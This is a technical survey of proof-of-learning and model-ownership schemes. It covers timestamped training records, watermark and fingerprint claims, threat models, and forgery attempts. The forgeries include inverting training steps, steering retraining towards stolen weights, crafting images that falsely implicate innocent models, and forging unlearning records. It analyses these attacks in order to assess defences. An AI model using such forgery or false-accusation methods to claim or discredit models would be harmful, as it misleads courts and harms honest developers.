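To claim the original model, a thief would need a training record that ends in its weights. Liu and colleagues object that PoL offers no protection against a thief who is willing to do all the work of producing one. Chang and colleagues accept that a thief with no limit on effort could always succeed by searching through every possible training record until one ended in the stolen model. They regard such attacks as pointless, because the thief would do better to train a model honestly.

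That is true of a thief who only wants a good model, but one who wants a court to take the model away from a competitor may gain far more than the cost of one training run. The cost requirement also compares amounts of computation, not money, so if computing becomes cheaper between the original run and the dispute, a forgery that takes as many steps as honest training could cost a fraction of what the trainer paid.

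### The stolen record and the question of dates

If the thief is an employee who copies the checkpoints, batch lists and settings along with the model, the stolen record will pass every test because it is genuine. Chang and colleagues define a successful attack as one in which the verifier accepts the forged record rather than the honest one. When both records are the same files, the verifier can't choose between them by their contents and has to decide by who had them first.

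This is why Jia and colleagues have the prover encrypt and sign the finished log. The prover then publishes the result with a trusted timestamp or enters it in a public ledger where anyone can look up the date. For a large model, the prover can publish only the signature, which avoids uploading terabytes of checkpoints.

An accepted proof shows who trained a model mainly through its timestamp. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the training record, but they can still copy the encrypted file and replace the trainer's signature with another. Liu and colleagues suggest including the trainer's identity in the dated commitment, so that a verifier who decrypts a copied file finds the trainer's name inside.

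The effect of a timestamp depends on when the theft happens. In the following timeline, a trainer finishes a run on 1 March and publishes the signed record on 10 March.

| What the thief takes | What the thief publishes | Who has the earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| The full record, on 5 March | The same record under the thief's name, on 6 March | The thief |
| The final weights only, on 5 March | A hash of the weights, on 6 March | The thief for the weights, the trainer for a training record |
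| The encrypted file, on 11 March | The same file with a new signature, on 12 March | The trainer |
| The full record, on 20 March | The same record under the thief's name, on 21 March | The trainer |
| The final weights only, on 20 March | A forged record, in May | The trainer |

If the court goes by dates, the trainer is safe after 10 March even from a perfect forgery. Before then, a thief with the full record can register it first and look like the trainer. A thief with only the weights has a weaker claim, because the hash of 6 March shows that the thief had the model, but the thief must still explain how the trainer could produce a complete training record four days later.

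The trainer can shorten the dangerous period by publishing a dated hash of each checkpoint as the run proceeds. If a thief copied everything on 5 March, the trainer would already have published hashes going back to the start of the run. An intruder who broke in halfway through could still take the partial run and finish it, but would have no hashes for the first half dated as early as the trainer's.

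This requires somebody to run the registry and a court to trust it. Liu and colleagues call timestamping a strong assumption, since it needs another trusted party or a blockchain, and in 2023 they knew of no existing model that had a timestamp. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build their method on a registry that treats the later of two competing fingerprints as invalid, but they add that there are no mature legal provisions for this role. A rule that favours the earliest registration would also work against honest developers who never registered, currently most of them, because a thief could register their models first.

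### False claims against innocent developers

An early timestamp does not prevent false accusations based on watermarks or fingerprints. Asokan's warning about accusers who craft misleading test inputs comes from his work with Liu and colleagues. To make the accuser's task as hard as they could, they required the accuser to commit to timestamped inputs before the suspect model existed, without knowing anything about its weights or design.

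The accuser trains a model and several others on similar data. It then slightly alters 100 images until all these models give the wrong answers it wants. Models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, so a model somebody else trains later will often make the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested six ownership schemes. At a moderate threshold for the share of matching answers, false claims succeeded against all six on every dataset. They still succeeded against most schemes at the strictest threshold, which the judge sets using models that really are stolen. One target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. For the five schemes that count matching answers, Rekognition gave the planted answer on about 68% of the images, above the strictest thresholds, which were 59% or lower. Crafting the images took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting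 the time to train the accuser's models.

The accuser's model does not have to be as good as its target. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3%. Developers can defend themselves by training on deliberately altered images, which cut the share of matching answers in one test from 94.3% to 32.5%. This training also lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The judge could instead train a few independent models and throw out any claim that implicates them all, although an accuser who can bring many disputes might learn to craft inputs that do not implicate the judge's models.

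Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. The accuser registers unusually easy images, to which every competent model gives the same confident answer. For one method, tested on pictures of dogs, this reduced the average distance between the accuser's model and unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093. Models that had actually reused the accuser's averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models looked more suspicious than the reused ones. As a remedy, the owner chooses a string of bits in advance and adjusts the test images until its model's responses spell out that string, which an unrelated model is unlikely to do by chance. In their experiments, this stopped every false claim and still detected every reused model.

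PoL is much less exposed than fingerprinting to accusations prepared in advance. Many models can satisfy a fingerprint, including models that do not exist yet, but a PoL has to end in one particular set of weights. A record dated before the innocent developer's training run cannot end in weights that the run had yet to produce. PoL also misses surrogates because it applies only to one exact set of weights.

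### PoLO's chained watermarks

Deng and colleagues try to prove effort and ownership together. Their method, PoLO, divides training into stretches called shards and embeds a different watermark in the weights during each one. The watermark for shard $x$ depends on the hash

$$\mathcal{H}_{x-1} = \mathbb{H}(W_{x-1},\, x,\, \mu,\, id_{\mathcal{P}})$$

where $W_{x-1}$ is the checkpoint at the end of the previous shard, $\mu$ is a secret number that the verifier issues when the prover registers, and $id_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the prover's identity. The hash determines the bits of the watermark, the key for reading them and the weights that will hold them. A shard ends once at least 99% of the bits are readable, which takes one or more epochs. If anyone changes a checkpoint, the watermarks in all later shards no longer match.

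The verifier asks for two neighbouring checkpoints and measures the later one's accuracy on a public test set. It then computes the expected watermark from the earlier checkpoint and compares it with the watermark in the later one. The proof passes if at least 70% of the bits agree. The verifier does not repeat any training or need the training data.

Deng and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and dataset. Making the proof added less than 40 seconds to training runs that lasted between 15 minutes and about 7 hours. With watermarks of 2,048 bits, verification took between 1.4% and 9.4% of the time needed for PoL. With 512 bits, it took up to 25%, because shorter watermarks produce more shards to check. The comparison somewhat overstates PoLO's advantage, since the PoL verifier in these tests replayed nearly the whole run. Verification took under a minute for a short fine-tuning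 run of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, while replay took 77 minutes.

Two forgeries have been tested. One overwrites selected weights with the thief's own watermark. This takes a few minutes at most but damages the model. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 43%, for example, though another's fell by only about 11 points. The other retrains all the weights to remove the owner's watermark and insert a new one. It preserved most of the accuracy and took between 1.03 and 4.5 times as much computation as an honest run.

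The summary of *PoLO* reports over 90% detection of the owner's watermark after attacks, but this is true only of the overwriting attack. After full retraining, the share of matching bits ranged from 64% to 98%, and in 4 of 24 settings it fell below the 70% needed to pass. In those four settings, the thief would have left the owner without a valid watermark, using 1.7 to 2.7 times the resources of honest training. A lower threshold might have kept the watermark valid, since an unrelated model should match about half the bits by chance and even the worst result was about six standard deviations above that.

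PoLO's security depends heavily on the market in which people use it. Deng and colleagues assume that marketplaces refuse to list a model without a registered watermark, so a thief gains nothing by merely removing one. They also treat any attack that costs as much as honest training as irrational. The scheme needs a secret number from the verifier before training starts, so it cannot protect models that already exist. It may even help a thief claim such a model, because the verification procedure does not test the initial weights. The thief could apparently register, start from an unmarked stolen model and train it for a few shards, each with a proper watermark in the thief's name. Deng and colleagues exclude distillation and theft by insiders from the attacks PoLO is meant to stop.

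## What the thief is assumed to know

PoLO leaves theft by insiders out of its threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker under which a security scheme should hold. Every proof of training has a threat model, even if it is unstated. Researchers can disagree about whether a scheme is secure simply because they make different assumptions about the thief.

### The five parts of a threat model

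For a proof of training, a threat model has to cover five things:

- Knowledge: what information the thief has, such as the final weights, the training data or the verifier's threshold.
- Control: what the thief can choose or change, such as the settings listed in the forged record.
- Budget: how much computation the thief can spend on the forgery.
- Time: when the theft happens, compared with the training run and any dated commitment.
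- Trust: which people and machines have to behave properly for the scheme to work.

An employee who copies the final weights a year after the trainer published a signed record is a much weaker opponent than one who copies every checkpoint during the run, even if both understand the scheme equally well.

Suppose one thief can see and do everything that another can, and has at least as large a budget. A scheme that stops the stronger thief also stops the weaker one, and the stronger thief can make any forgery the weaker one can. But a scheme that stops the weaker thief may fail against the stronger one. Many thieves cannot be ranked this way, for example when one knows only the training data and another knows only the threshold.

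### Knowledge and control

Knowing the threshold $\delta$ tells the thief how much error the verifier will tolerate. Control over the checkpoint interval $k$ is more powerful than this knowledge, because a longer interval forces the verifier to tolerate more error.

This difference was central to a dispute over an early forgery. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues altered training data so that the verifier's replay would land within the threshold. On CIFAR-100 they used an interval $k$ of 100 steps and a threshold of 0.1, which lets the replayed weights differ by about 10%. Fang and colleagues could not get the forgery to work after they cut both numbers by a factor of ten. They objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the thief choose $k$, when the verifier should set it. In an ownership dispute, however, each prover in effect chooses its own $k$ unless somebody fixed it in advance, because the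 checkpoints were saved before the case began.

In an earlier blog post, Fang and colleagues suspected that Zhang and colleagues' experiments relied on another hidden assumption, that the same machine both makes and checks the proofs. The honest proofs in those experiments had reproduction errors about a tenth the size of those in the original PoL experiments, and Fang and colleagues could think of no other explanation for errors that small. If they are right, the results may not carry over to a court's expert, who would use a different computer.

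A thief may also be able to invent a learning rate without knowing the trainer's, because a PoL verifier cannot check that the real run used the settings in the record. Jia and colleagues limit this freedom by requiring the training algorithm to come from an accepted list. Chang and colleagues instead assume that provers submit their algorithms as executable programs, which the verifier can run but cannot easily inspect. A thief could hide the stolen weights in such a program and have it steer towards them. Jia and colleagues would reject this program as malformed, but Chang and colleagues doubt that a verifier would notice. They argue that asking for readable pseudocode would not help much, because the verifier would have to reimplement every algorithm.

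Likewise, a thief may have the training data without being free to alter it. Jia and colleagues assume the thief has the data and can alter it. If provers must commit to their data, the thief can still invent examples but must do so before submitting the record. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the prover freely chooses or forges the committed dataset, so its guarantee does not cover a thief who makes up a dataset to fit the stolen weights.

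### Six threat models compared

The table below compares six threat models, four of which concern a thief who claims a stolen model. *Provenance of Training without Training Data*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, uses one of these four. Their method checks whether a sequence of checkpoints has six properties that they expect of a genuine run, and does not replay any training.

In the two schemes from 2026, the attacker is a dishonest trainer. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a company hired to train a model followed the agreed procedure. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) certifies which data went into a training run. Neither scheme settles ownership, but both deal with an attacker who controls the computers and knows the rules.

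| Threat model | What the attacker knows or has | What the attacker lacks or cannot do | What the attacker controls | The verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Weights, architecture, settings, training data | The trainer's random choices and hardware noise | The data in the forged record | Trusted, and sees the record and the data needed for replay |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | The stolen model and the full design of the scheme | More than about 10% as much data as the trainer | The forged checkpoints | Sees checkpoints but no training data |
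| Fang and colleagues | Weights, architecture, training data or similar data, $\delta$, $Q$, the rule for choosing what to check | Intermediate checkpoints, the trainer's random choices, anything else from the run | The data and settings in the forged record, but not $k$ | Trusted, and receives the data through a secure channel |
| Chang and colleagues | Weights, architecture, settings, training data, random seed | Two shortcuts that would make forgery cheap | The programs, data and checkpoints behind the forged record | Trusted, but sees no training data |
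| Su and colleagues | The task, its data and the verification rules | Advance knowledge of which intervals the verifier will check | Hardware, software and evidence, until it commits to the evidence | A committee with an honest majority |
| Liu and Sharma | The whole training set-up | Ways to break standard cryptography, predict the checks or tamper with the program that records the run | Training code, data, memory and storage | Trusted, and has the initial weights |

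The 10% limit on the thief's data comes from Chang and colleagues' account of the earlier scheme. They consider the limit unrealistic because trainers often use public datasets that a thief can download. In a setting they consider more realistic, they report a successful attack on the scheme using a slightly modified version of a known forgery. Liu, Li and colleagues had tested their scheme against attackers who knew its full design, but it was still vulnerable to a thief with more data than they had assumed.

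Fang and colleagues' thief knows how the verifier will check the record, which Jia and colleagues' thief does not, but may know less about the training. Fang and colleagues withhold all other information from training. Taken literally, that includes settings such as the learning rate, which Jia and colleagues let the thief know. Fang and colleagues do not say when the theft happens. A thief without intermediate checkpoints could be an outsider who took the finished model, but probably not an employee with access to the training servers.

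Chang and colleagues give their thief the most knowledge about the training run, including the random seed. They rely on two assumptions about running time on a fixed machine, rather than on the thief's ignorance.

The first assumption is that, without using the stolen weights, the thief cannot get to them from an honest starting point with less computation than the trainer used. Chang and colleagues argue that a thief with a more efficient method would train a model honestly instead, and that the trainer would probably have used the method too. This argument does not distinguish training a good model from arriving at one particular set of weights. The assumption is more plausible than the argument for it, since even rerunning the trainer's method normally produces different weights. But the formal version also rules out efficient methods that use the stolen weights and reach them only with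 certain data, and the argument gives no reason to think that such methods do not exist.

The second assumption concerns a single update. Suppose the thief wants the training algorithm $g_i$ to change the weights by a chosen amount $\Delta$, and uses a procedure $f$ to find data that will make it do so. Chang and colleagues assume that

$$\text{Cost}(f) > \text{Cost}(g_i)$$

unless $g_i$ produces $\Delta$ whatever the data. In other words, finding data to order takes more effort than an ordinary training step. The exception covers algorithms that barely respond to their data, such as one whose learning rate is almost zero.

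Their general reason is that checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it. Fang and colleagues' analysis of the 2021 forgery offers some support. They estimate that each round of the forgery's search for suitable data takes about as much computation as running the model 43 times, compared with 3 times for an ordinary training step. But this estimate is for one search method, and a better one could need much less computation.

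### Knowledge of the architecture

Jia, Fang, Chang and their colleagues all assume that the thief knows the architecture. Anyone with the weights can work out most of it. A weights file contains arrays of numbers, usually with names, and their shapes show how many layers the model has and how large they are. For instance, if the first array in an image classifier measures 16 × 3 × 3 × 3, the first layer probably applies 16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Developers also commonly store a model with a configuration file that describes its architecture, because nobody can run the model without that information.

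Some design choices cannot be determined from the shapes of the arrays. A language model's attention heads are units that relate words to one another in parallel, and a 4,096 × 4,096 array could serve 32 heads of size 128 or 64 heads of size 64. A thief can try both and see which produces sensible text.

The thief often has few designs to try. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats four families of language models, OPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, as variations on one design. It lists two ways of keeping the numbers in a steady range, two of marking word positions, three of arranging attention, and two non-linear functions. That makes 24 combinations, and the names and shapes of the arrays would rule out most of them.

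Keeping the architecture secret would not help much, even if the thief had to guess it. When two provers claim the same weights, both must name an architecture that fits them, so naming it cannot show which prover did the training. The architecture also contains no information about the trainer's starting weights, batches or checkpoints. A forger can use it to draw random initial weights of the right shape, but the stolen file already makes that possible. An unusual architecture may still be a valuable trade secret, and dated design documents could help show who invented it, but they would not show who trained the model.

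A thief who can only query the model has no weights file to examine and may not know the architecture, though Jia and colleagues note that some attacks use side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing. Not knowing the architecture may make it harder to train a good surrogate, but the thief can choose a different one because a surrogate only has to imitate the original's answers.

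Whether this thief knows the architecture makes no difference to the PoL of the original model, because the thief cannot submit a record that ends in weights they do not have. If they claim the original anyway, the court can ask both parties to produce the weights. When the surrogate's architecture differs from the original's, an expert cannot compare the two sets of weights one by one and has to test how the models behave instead.

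### Kerckhoffs's principle and the choice of a key

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a small piece of information that the cipher's users can easily change, should have to stay secret. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Fewer people need to know a key than a method, and users can replace a leaked key quickly, while replacing a method is slow and expensive.

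The principle suits legal disputes well, because the parties will want to examine and challenge the expert's method. If the law fixed $\delta$ and $Q$, as Jia and colleagues suggest, a thief could look them up. Fang and colleagues are inconsistent. In their main threat model, the thief may know both values, but in an appendix they criticise Zhang and colleagues for assuming that the thief knows $\delta$, arguing that the verifier has no reason to reveal it. The main threat model is the safer choice, because a scheme that depends on a secret $\delta$ could fail for every model it protects as soon as one expert's report became public.

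A key is useful for a proof of training only if the thief does not have it, cannot guess it, and cannot pass off an invented one as real. A random seed can fail the last condition even if it is impossible to guess, because a thief can make up another seed, and a verifier who has no earlier commitment to the trainer's seed cannot tell which is genuine.

The architecture and most settings cannot serve as the secret that proves who trained the model, because they have so few plausible values that a thief could guess them. The final weights are impossible to guess, but the thief has already stolen them. Intermediate checkpoints are more promising against an outsider who took only the finished model, provided the trainer committed to them before the dispute, but an insider may have copied them too.

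Private training data can also serve as a key. *Membership is Ownership* assumes that the thief has the stolen weights and perhaps some similar images, but not the private images that the owner uses as evidence. This assumption may fail if the thief was an insider, because someone with access to the weights may also have access to the images. The owner could keep other training images in reserve, but a thief who copied the whole dataset would have those too.

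A private signing key meets all three conditions if the trainer keeps it safe and has registered the matching public key. But a thief can sign a forged record with a key of their own.

The random choice of what to check is a particularly good key because it need not exist until the verifier uses it, so there is nothing to steal beforehand. In OVIG, the company doing the training knows the rules in advance and commits to its evidence before a random draw decides which intervals the committee will replay. Every check uses a new draw. This makes it risky to leave false steps in a record, but it doesn't protect against a thief who has stolen the genuine record.

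Liu and Sharma's practical system departs somewhat from Kerckhoffs's principle, because its security depends on the attacker failing to understand software that the attacker already has. The system runs a deliberately obscure program on the trainer's own computer to sign the record of the training run. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or alter it undetected. Their mathematical proofs instead assume a cryptographically secure method, but they chose the obscure program for the practical system because it is faster.

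### Trust in the verifier

The trusted verifier in PoL has to keep the prover's secrets as well as reach the right verdict. Jia and Fang and their colleagues assume that the thief does not know the random choices made in training, but if the verifier leaked the files it needs for the replay, the thief would have those choices and the rest of the genuine record.

The trainer's record could leak in court without any dishonesty, because parties to a lawsuit often have to show each other their evidence. A thief might then see the record before submitting their own. To prevent this, the court could make both sides file commitments to their complete records first, and then let only a neutral expert see the files.

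Fang and colleagues recommend sending the training data to the verifier over a secure channel, but Chang and colleagues object that privacy law may forbid sending it even to an honest verifier. A hospital might face this problem with a model trained on patients' records. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a check that does not use the training data.

Liang and colleagues assume a less trustworthy verifier, which they call semi-honest. It follows the procedure and reports the result correctly, but may try to learn the weights or the training data. They protect these secrets with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The trainer commits to the weights, the verifier chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the committed model gets on them. This proves how well the model performs but not how anyone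 trained it, so a thief with a copy of the weights could produce the same proof.

A semi-honest verifier still gives an honest verdict. Su and colleagues allow for some dishonest verdicts by using an odd-sized committee and assuming that most members are honest. A committee of seven can reach the right decision even if three members lie. But the scheme does not keep data private during a dispute, so a larger committee could mean more people who might leak it.

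Su and colleagues also assume that someone sets the error tolerance $\delta$ honestly before training begins. In a PoL dispute, the verifier may set $\delta$ itself. A corrupt or careless verifier could choose a value so loose that a forged proof passes even if the verifier reports every replay truthfully.

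## Whether holding the final weights makes a false proof cheap

Anyone who claims a stolen model has its final weights, so a proof of training cannot rely on keeping them secret. PoL relies instead on the claim that knowing where a training run ended does not help a thief find a cheaper route to the same weights. If it did help, the thief could make a valid record with less computation than the trainer used. Replaying more steps would not expose the thief, because every step in the record would be genuine. (Some forged records pass even though their steps are false, but those exploit weaknesses in the verifier's checks.)

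Jia and colleagues considered two ways a thief could construct a false proof. In what they call an inverse gradient method, the thief starts from the stolen weights and works back towards a random initialization. In directed retraining, the thief starts from a random initialization and steers training towards the stolen weights.

### Running training backwards

To undo a training step, the thief has to find the earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that led to the known weights $W_t$. Rearranged, the formula for a training step gives the equation that Jia and colleagues' thief has to solve:

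$$W_{t-1} = W_t + \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{t-1})$$

The unknown $W_{t-1}$ appears on both sides, so the thief cannot calculate the gradient without already knowing those weights. The usual approach is to guess them, compute the gradient there, and use the remaining error to improve the guess. Every guess takes at least one gradient, so undoing a step this way is at least as much work as the step itself.

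The model with a single weight shows how a shortcut could defeat this argument. With an input of 2, a correct output of 6 and a learning rate of 0.05, each training step changes the weight from $w$ to $0.6w + 1.2$. To undo a step, the thief subtracts 1.2 and divides by 0.6, which takes 1.8 back to 1. The thief could also write out a whole run without training anything, because the weight after $t$ steps from a start of $w_0$ is $3 - (3 - w_0) \times 0.6^t$. This works because the gradient is a linear function of the weight. Jia and colleagues know of no such formula for deep networks, but they have not shown that none exists.

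They did measure how much work the guessing takes. They compared three equation solvers on a very small model and chose Newton-Krylov, which converged fastest. They then used it to undo 50 training steps of LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and repeated the experiment 35 times. The solver needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did.

A thief might try to save effort by using a higher learning rate, so that fewer, longer steps lead back to the start. On LeNet-5, this soon produced invalid records. At learning rates above 0.0001, the gap between a recorded checkpoint and the result of replaying the step grew quickly after a few steps.

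The results for larger networks were less clear. When Jia and colleagues undid 50 training steps of ResNet-20, the largest replay error was about 3.4 units, or 4.8% of the distance between two unrelated models, compared with about 0.1% for honest training. A verifier would reject that record with a threshold of 0.7, roughly what their plain-language account implies, but accept it with the released code's default of 10, which is for checkpoints 100 steps apart. The code's default limit on the largest difference in any single weight would catch the forgery, because the error by that measure was 18% of the reference distance.

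The thief also has to arrive at initial weights that look random. Jia and colleagues trained networks for only 50 steps, undid all 50, and applied the test for initial weights to the result. ResNet-20's average p-value was 0.044, above the cut-off of 0.01, but the lowest was about $10^{-28}$, and one failing layer is enough for rejection. ResNet-50's average was below $10^{-12}$. The example of the single weight helps explain these failures, since ten steps back from 2.741 take it to about −40, which no standard method of drawing initial weights would produce.

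These failures are evidence that inversion is difficult, but they don't establish a minimum amount of computation for it. Jia and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers on 50 steps, while their full training runs had 78,000. Somebody may also find a better method. Even the rule of one gradient per step gives a minimum only for a forged run of a given length, and the verifier's checks don't require the forged run to be as long as the real one. The thief could also claim to have trained on smaller batches, whose gradients take less computation.

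### Entropy does not measure effort

Jia and colleagues support their case with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that rises with the number of likely possibilities. They had already argued that hardware noise makes the entropy of training grow with every step. For a step in reverse, they add a second source of uncertainty:

$$H(W_{t-1} \mid W_t) = H(z_0) + H(\eta \, \nabla_{W_{t-1}} \mathcal{L} \mid W_t)$$

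The first term is the entropy of the hardware noise $z_0$. The second is the uncertainty about which gradient led to $W_t$. For example, the single weight can reach 1.8 from 1 if the training example's correct output is 6, or from about 1.67 if it is 4. Someone who sees only the 1.8 cannot tell which happened.

From this, Jia and colleagues derive their Theorem 2, $H(\Theta_{-T}) \ge H(\Theta_T)$, where $\Theta_T$ is the training run and $\Theta_{-T}$ is the run in reverse. The two sides are equal only if the later weights completely determine the gradient that led to them. They suspect that deep networks usually have several possible gradients, but left this for others to verify.

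A sequence has the same entropy whether it is read forwards or backwards, so the trainer's own run has the same entropy in both directions. The theorem's inequality is therefore informative only about a different backward process, such as one in which the thief can pick any batches.

Entropy measures how many paths are possible, not how hard it is to find one. There are 999,999 ways to write a million as an ordered sum of two positive whole numbers, and anyone can name one at once. A product of two large primes has only one pair of prime factors, but finding them can take years of computation. A large number of backward paths makes it hopeless to look for the trainer's exact path, but it may make the task easier for a thief who needs only some valid path.

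Jia and colleagues conjecture that inversion never takes less computation than training (Conjecture 1). The conjecture covers only numerical root finding, so even if it is true, it does not rule out a method that constructs many steps at once, as the formula for the single weight does.

### Joining two runs or steering one

A thief working forwards can train a fresh network for a while, switch to the stolen weights, and train those a little further. Both parts of the record are valid, but the switch between them is a large jump that the verifier will find by checking the largest updates. Jia and colleagues found that training the fresh network for longer does not shrink the jump, which stays about as large as the distance between two unrelated models.

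Measurements by Fang and colleagues help to explain this. A trained ResNet-20 was closer to a network with all weights at zero (about 55.5 units) than to an independently trained copy (about 71 units). Measured from zero, the two copies therefore lay in directions about 80 degrees apart. Ordinary training takes the fresh network to a different good model, far from the stolen one.

To close the gap, the thief could change the loss so that training also rewards closeness to the stolen weights $W_T$:

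$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}(f_{W_t}(x), y) + d(W'_t, W_T)$$

Adding this term would pull the new run toward the final weights, but the thief would have to include the formula in the record. Fang and colleagues say that this would practically be an admission of forgery. The verifier would see that the run used its own final weights before reaching them. Those weights would fail the test for a random start, and the thief has no separate proof for them.

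The thief might instead use an ordinary loss and invent training data that pull the weights towards $W_T$. The data determine where a training step leads, so they affect how far the new weights are from the stolen ones. Jia and colleagues argue that gradient methods cannot find such data because the distance to the stolen weights does not depend on the data, but that is true only of the distance before the step. In the one-weight model, a thief at weight 1 can reach 2.741 in a single valid step by changing the correct output from 6 to about 10.7.

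Finding data that move all 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 to the right values at once is much harder. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed ending a short training run with a single step that does this, but their search for the data did not converge. Fang and colleagues also tried and failed. They suspect that a single image, with 3,072 whole-number values, gives the thief too little control over so many weights. However, a batch of 128 images contains about 393,000 values, more than the number of weights, so the number of values alone does not make the search hopeless, though the restriction to whole numbers may.

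Jia and colleagues also report that the gradient-free searches they tried needed far more computation than training.

### The cheapness assumption

Fang and colleagues turned the disputed claim into a formal assumption, which they call cheapness. Let $A_{D,W_T}$ be the set of valid records that use the dataset $D$ and end in the weights $W_T$. An algorithm $F$ receives the data and the final weights and produces one of these records, and $C$ is the cost of a record. The assumption is that every such algorithm satisfies

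$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(F(D, W_T))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P} \sim A_{D,W_T}}\big[C(\mathcal{P})\big]$$

In words, a thief who has the data and the final weights cannot produce a valid record at a lower average cost than honest training. The average on the right is over the valid records honest training would produce, weighted by their probability. Chang and colleagues' later cost assumptions serve a similar purpose.

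An algorithm that violates the assumption is "$c$-cheap", meaning that its average computation is less than $cE$, where $E$ is the honest trainer's average computation and $0 \le c < 1$. With $c = 0.1$, the thief needs on average less than a tenth of the trainer's computation.

The formal version does not quite capture what a court would care about. It assigns an amount of work to each finished record, although two people may do very different amounts of work to produce the same one. A thief with the formula for the single weight could write out a thousand valid steps with very little work, but if the definition measured work by the number of steps, it would count the forgery as a lot of work. The definition also holds the dataset fixed, so it does not directly cover a thief who invents new data.

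Fang and colleagues did not prove or disprove the assumption. They proved something about what a $c$-cheap algorithm would have to look like. At least two thirds of the time, its records fall in a set that honest training would produce with a probability of at most

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{Var}(C(\mathcal{P}))}{\big((1-c)E - a\big)^2}, \qquad a = \sqrt{3\,\text{Var}(C(F(D,W_T)))}$$

This requires $a$ to be smaller than $(1-c)E$. The published formula has a plus sign in front of $a$, which makes the bound stronger than the proof supports. The variances are those of the work needed to produce honest records and forged ones.

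Suppose honest training takes 100 units of work on average, forging records takes just under 50, and both have a standard deviation of 5. Then $a$ is about 8.7 and $\zeta$ is about 0.015. At least two thirds of the forger's records fall in a set that honest training would produce at most 1.5% of the time.

Fang and colleagues call this property stability, because the forger keeps returning to records that are rare in honest training. They suggest that a verifier might use it to detect forgers. But the result follows almost directly from the definition. If records that take little computation are rare in honest training, someone who regularly produces them must be producing rare records. This doesn't show that such a forger cannot exist. Stability would also be hard to use in court, where the expert sees one record from each party, doesn't know how much the computation for honest runs to those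 exact weights would vary, and so might mistake an honest trainer who got lucky for a forger.

A second lemma concerns someone who keeps sampling honest records until they find one that took little work to produce. With the same numbers, this person would need at least about 110 attempts for a two-thirds chance of finding a record that took half the average work. The lemma does not limit a thief with a cleverer method. It also assumes that every sampled run ends in the stolen weights, which real retraining would almost never do.

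The question is hard to settle because of the shape of the loss. Some simple models have a convex loss with a single lowest point, like a bowl, and training to convergence leads to that point from any starting weights. The one-weight model, for example, always approaches 3. Two companies that honestly train such a model on the same data end up with the same weights and two valid records, so nobody can tell from the final weights who copied whom.

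Deep networks have non-convex losses with many low points, and separate runs usually end at different ones, so a rival is unlikely to reach the trainer's weights by ordinary retraining. Non-convexity also makes the assumption hard to prove, because nobody has a general account of how knowing one low point might help someone find another path to it. Fang and colleagues compare the problem to transferring knowledge from one model to another without losing anything, whereas existing transfer methods usually preserve only the model's behaviour. They left open whether a $c$-cheap algorithm exists.

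### Three attempts to reach known weights

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe their attempts most fully in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, an earlier version of the same work. They gave the thief the training data and tried three ways of making a valid training run end at the stolen weights.

The simplest method was to choose the order of the training examples. Fang and colleagues took one training step on each image separately and measured whether it brought the thief's network closer to the stolen one. No step did, whether the thief's network was at a random start or had already trained for 200 epochs. Since the gradient of a batch is the average of its images' gradients, they concluded that reordering the data was unlikely to work.

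This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because a batch can move the network closer to the target even if each of its images would move it farther away on its own. Suppose the target is 10 units away. One image moves the network 0.1 units towards it and 2 units to the left, and another moves it 0.1 units forward and 2 to the right. Either step alone would leave the network 10.1 units from the target, but the average of the two leaves it 9.9 units away. Ruling out reordering would therefore require testing whole batches.

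Fang and colleagues also tried inventing data. They alternated between adjusting the data to bring the network closer to the stolen weights and training the network on the adjusted data, but progress on one often set back the other. They note that a different way of balancing the two might still work.

The most successful attempt used a custom training rule based on regularized nonlinear acceleration, a legitimate technique that speeds up training by combining earlier points on the training path. The thief trains normally for a few steps, combines the resulting updates in the proportions that lead closest to the stolen weights, and presents those proportions as ordinary settings of the rule. With ten such combinations per epoch, ResNet-20 moved steadily closer to the stolen weights but was still a significant distance away after 200 epochs, the length of an honest run. A verifier who accepts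 only known training algorithms would also have reason to reject the rule.

Fang and colleagues concluded that there was no known way to find a valid path to a deep network's exact weights with little compute. They found forgeries that take little compute, but these pass verification without a valid path. They also warned that other methods may exist.

The final weights are more useful to a thief who will settle for a surrogate, since many different sets of weights might do. Fang and colleagues accept that PoL gives weaker protection in this case, though the thief still has to produce a valid record for the new model. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the work involved, which includes choosing or generating the data as well as training on them.

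### One model, two datasets

Research on machine unlearning has produced another kind of false training record. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR can entitle people to have their data deleted, and unlearning removes that data's influence from a trained model. The most reliable method is to retrain without the data, which is expensive, so a developer might keep the original model and forge a record of training without the data.

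*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a forger could do this. The forger keeps every checkpoint and replaces only the batches that contain the deleted data. For each one, the forger draws many candidate batches from the remaining data and picks the one whose update is closest to the original. If all the substitutes fall within the verifier's threshold, the same model has two acceptable records with different datasets. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same idea to denying that a particular person's data were in the training set.

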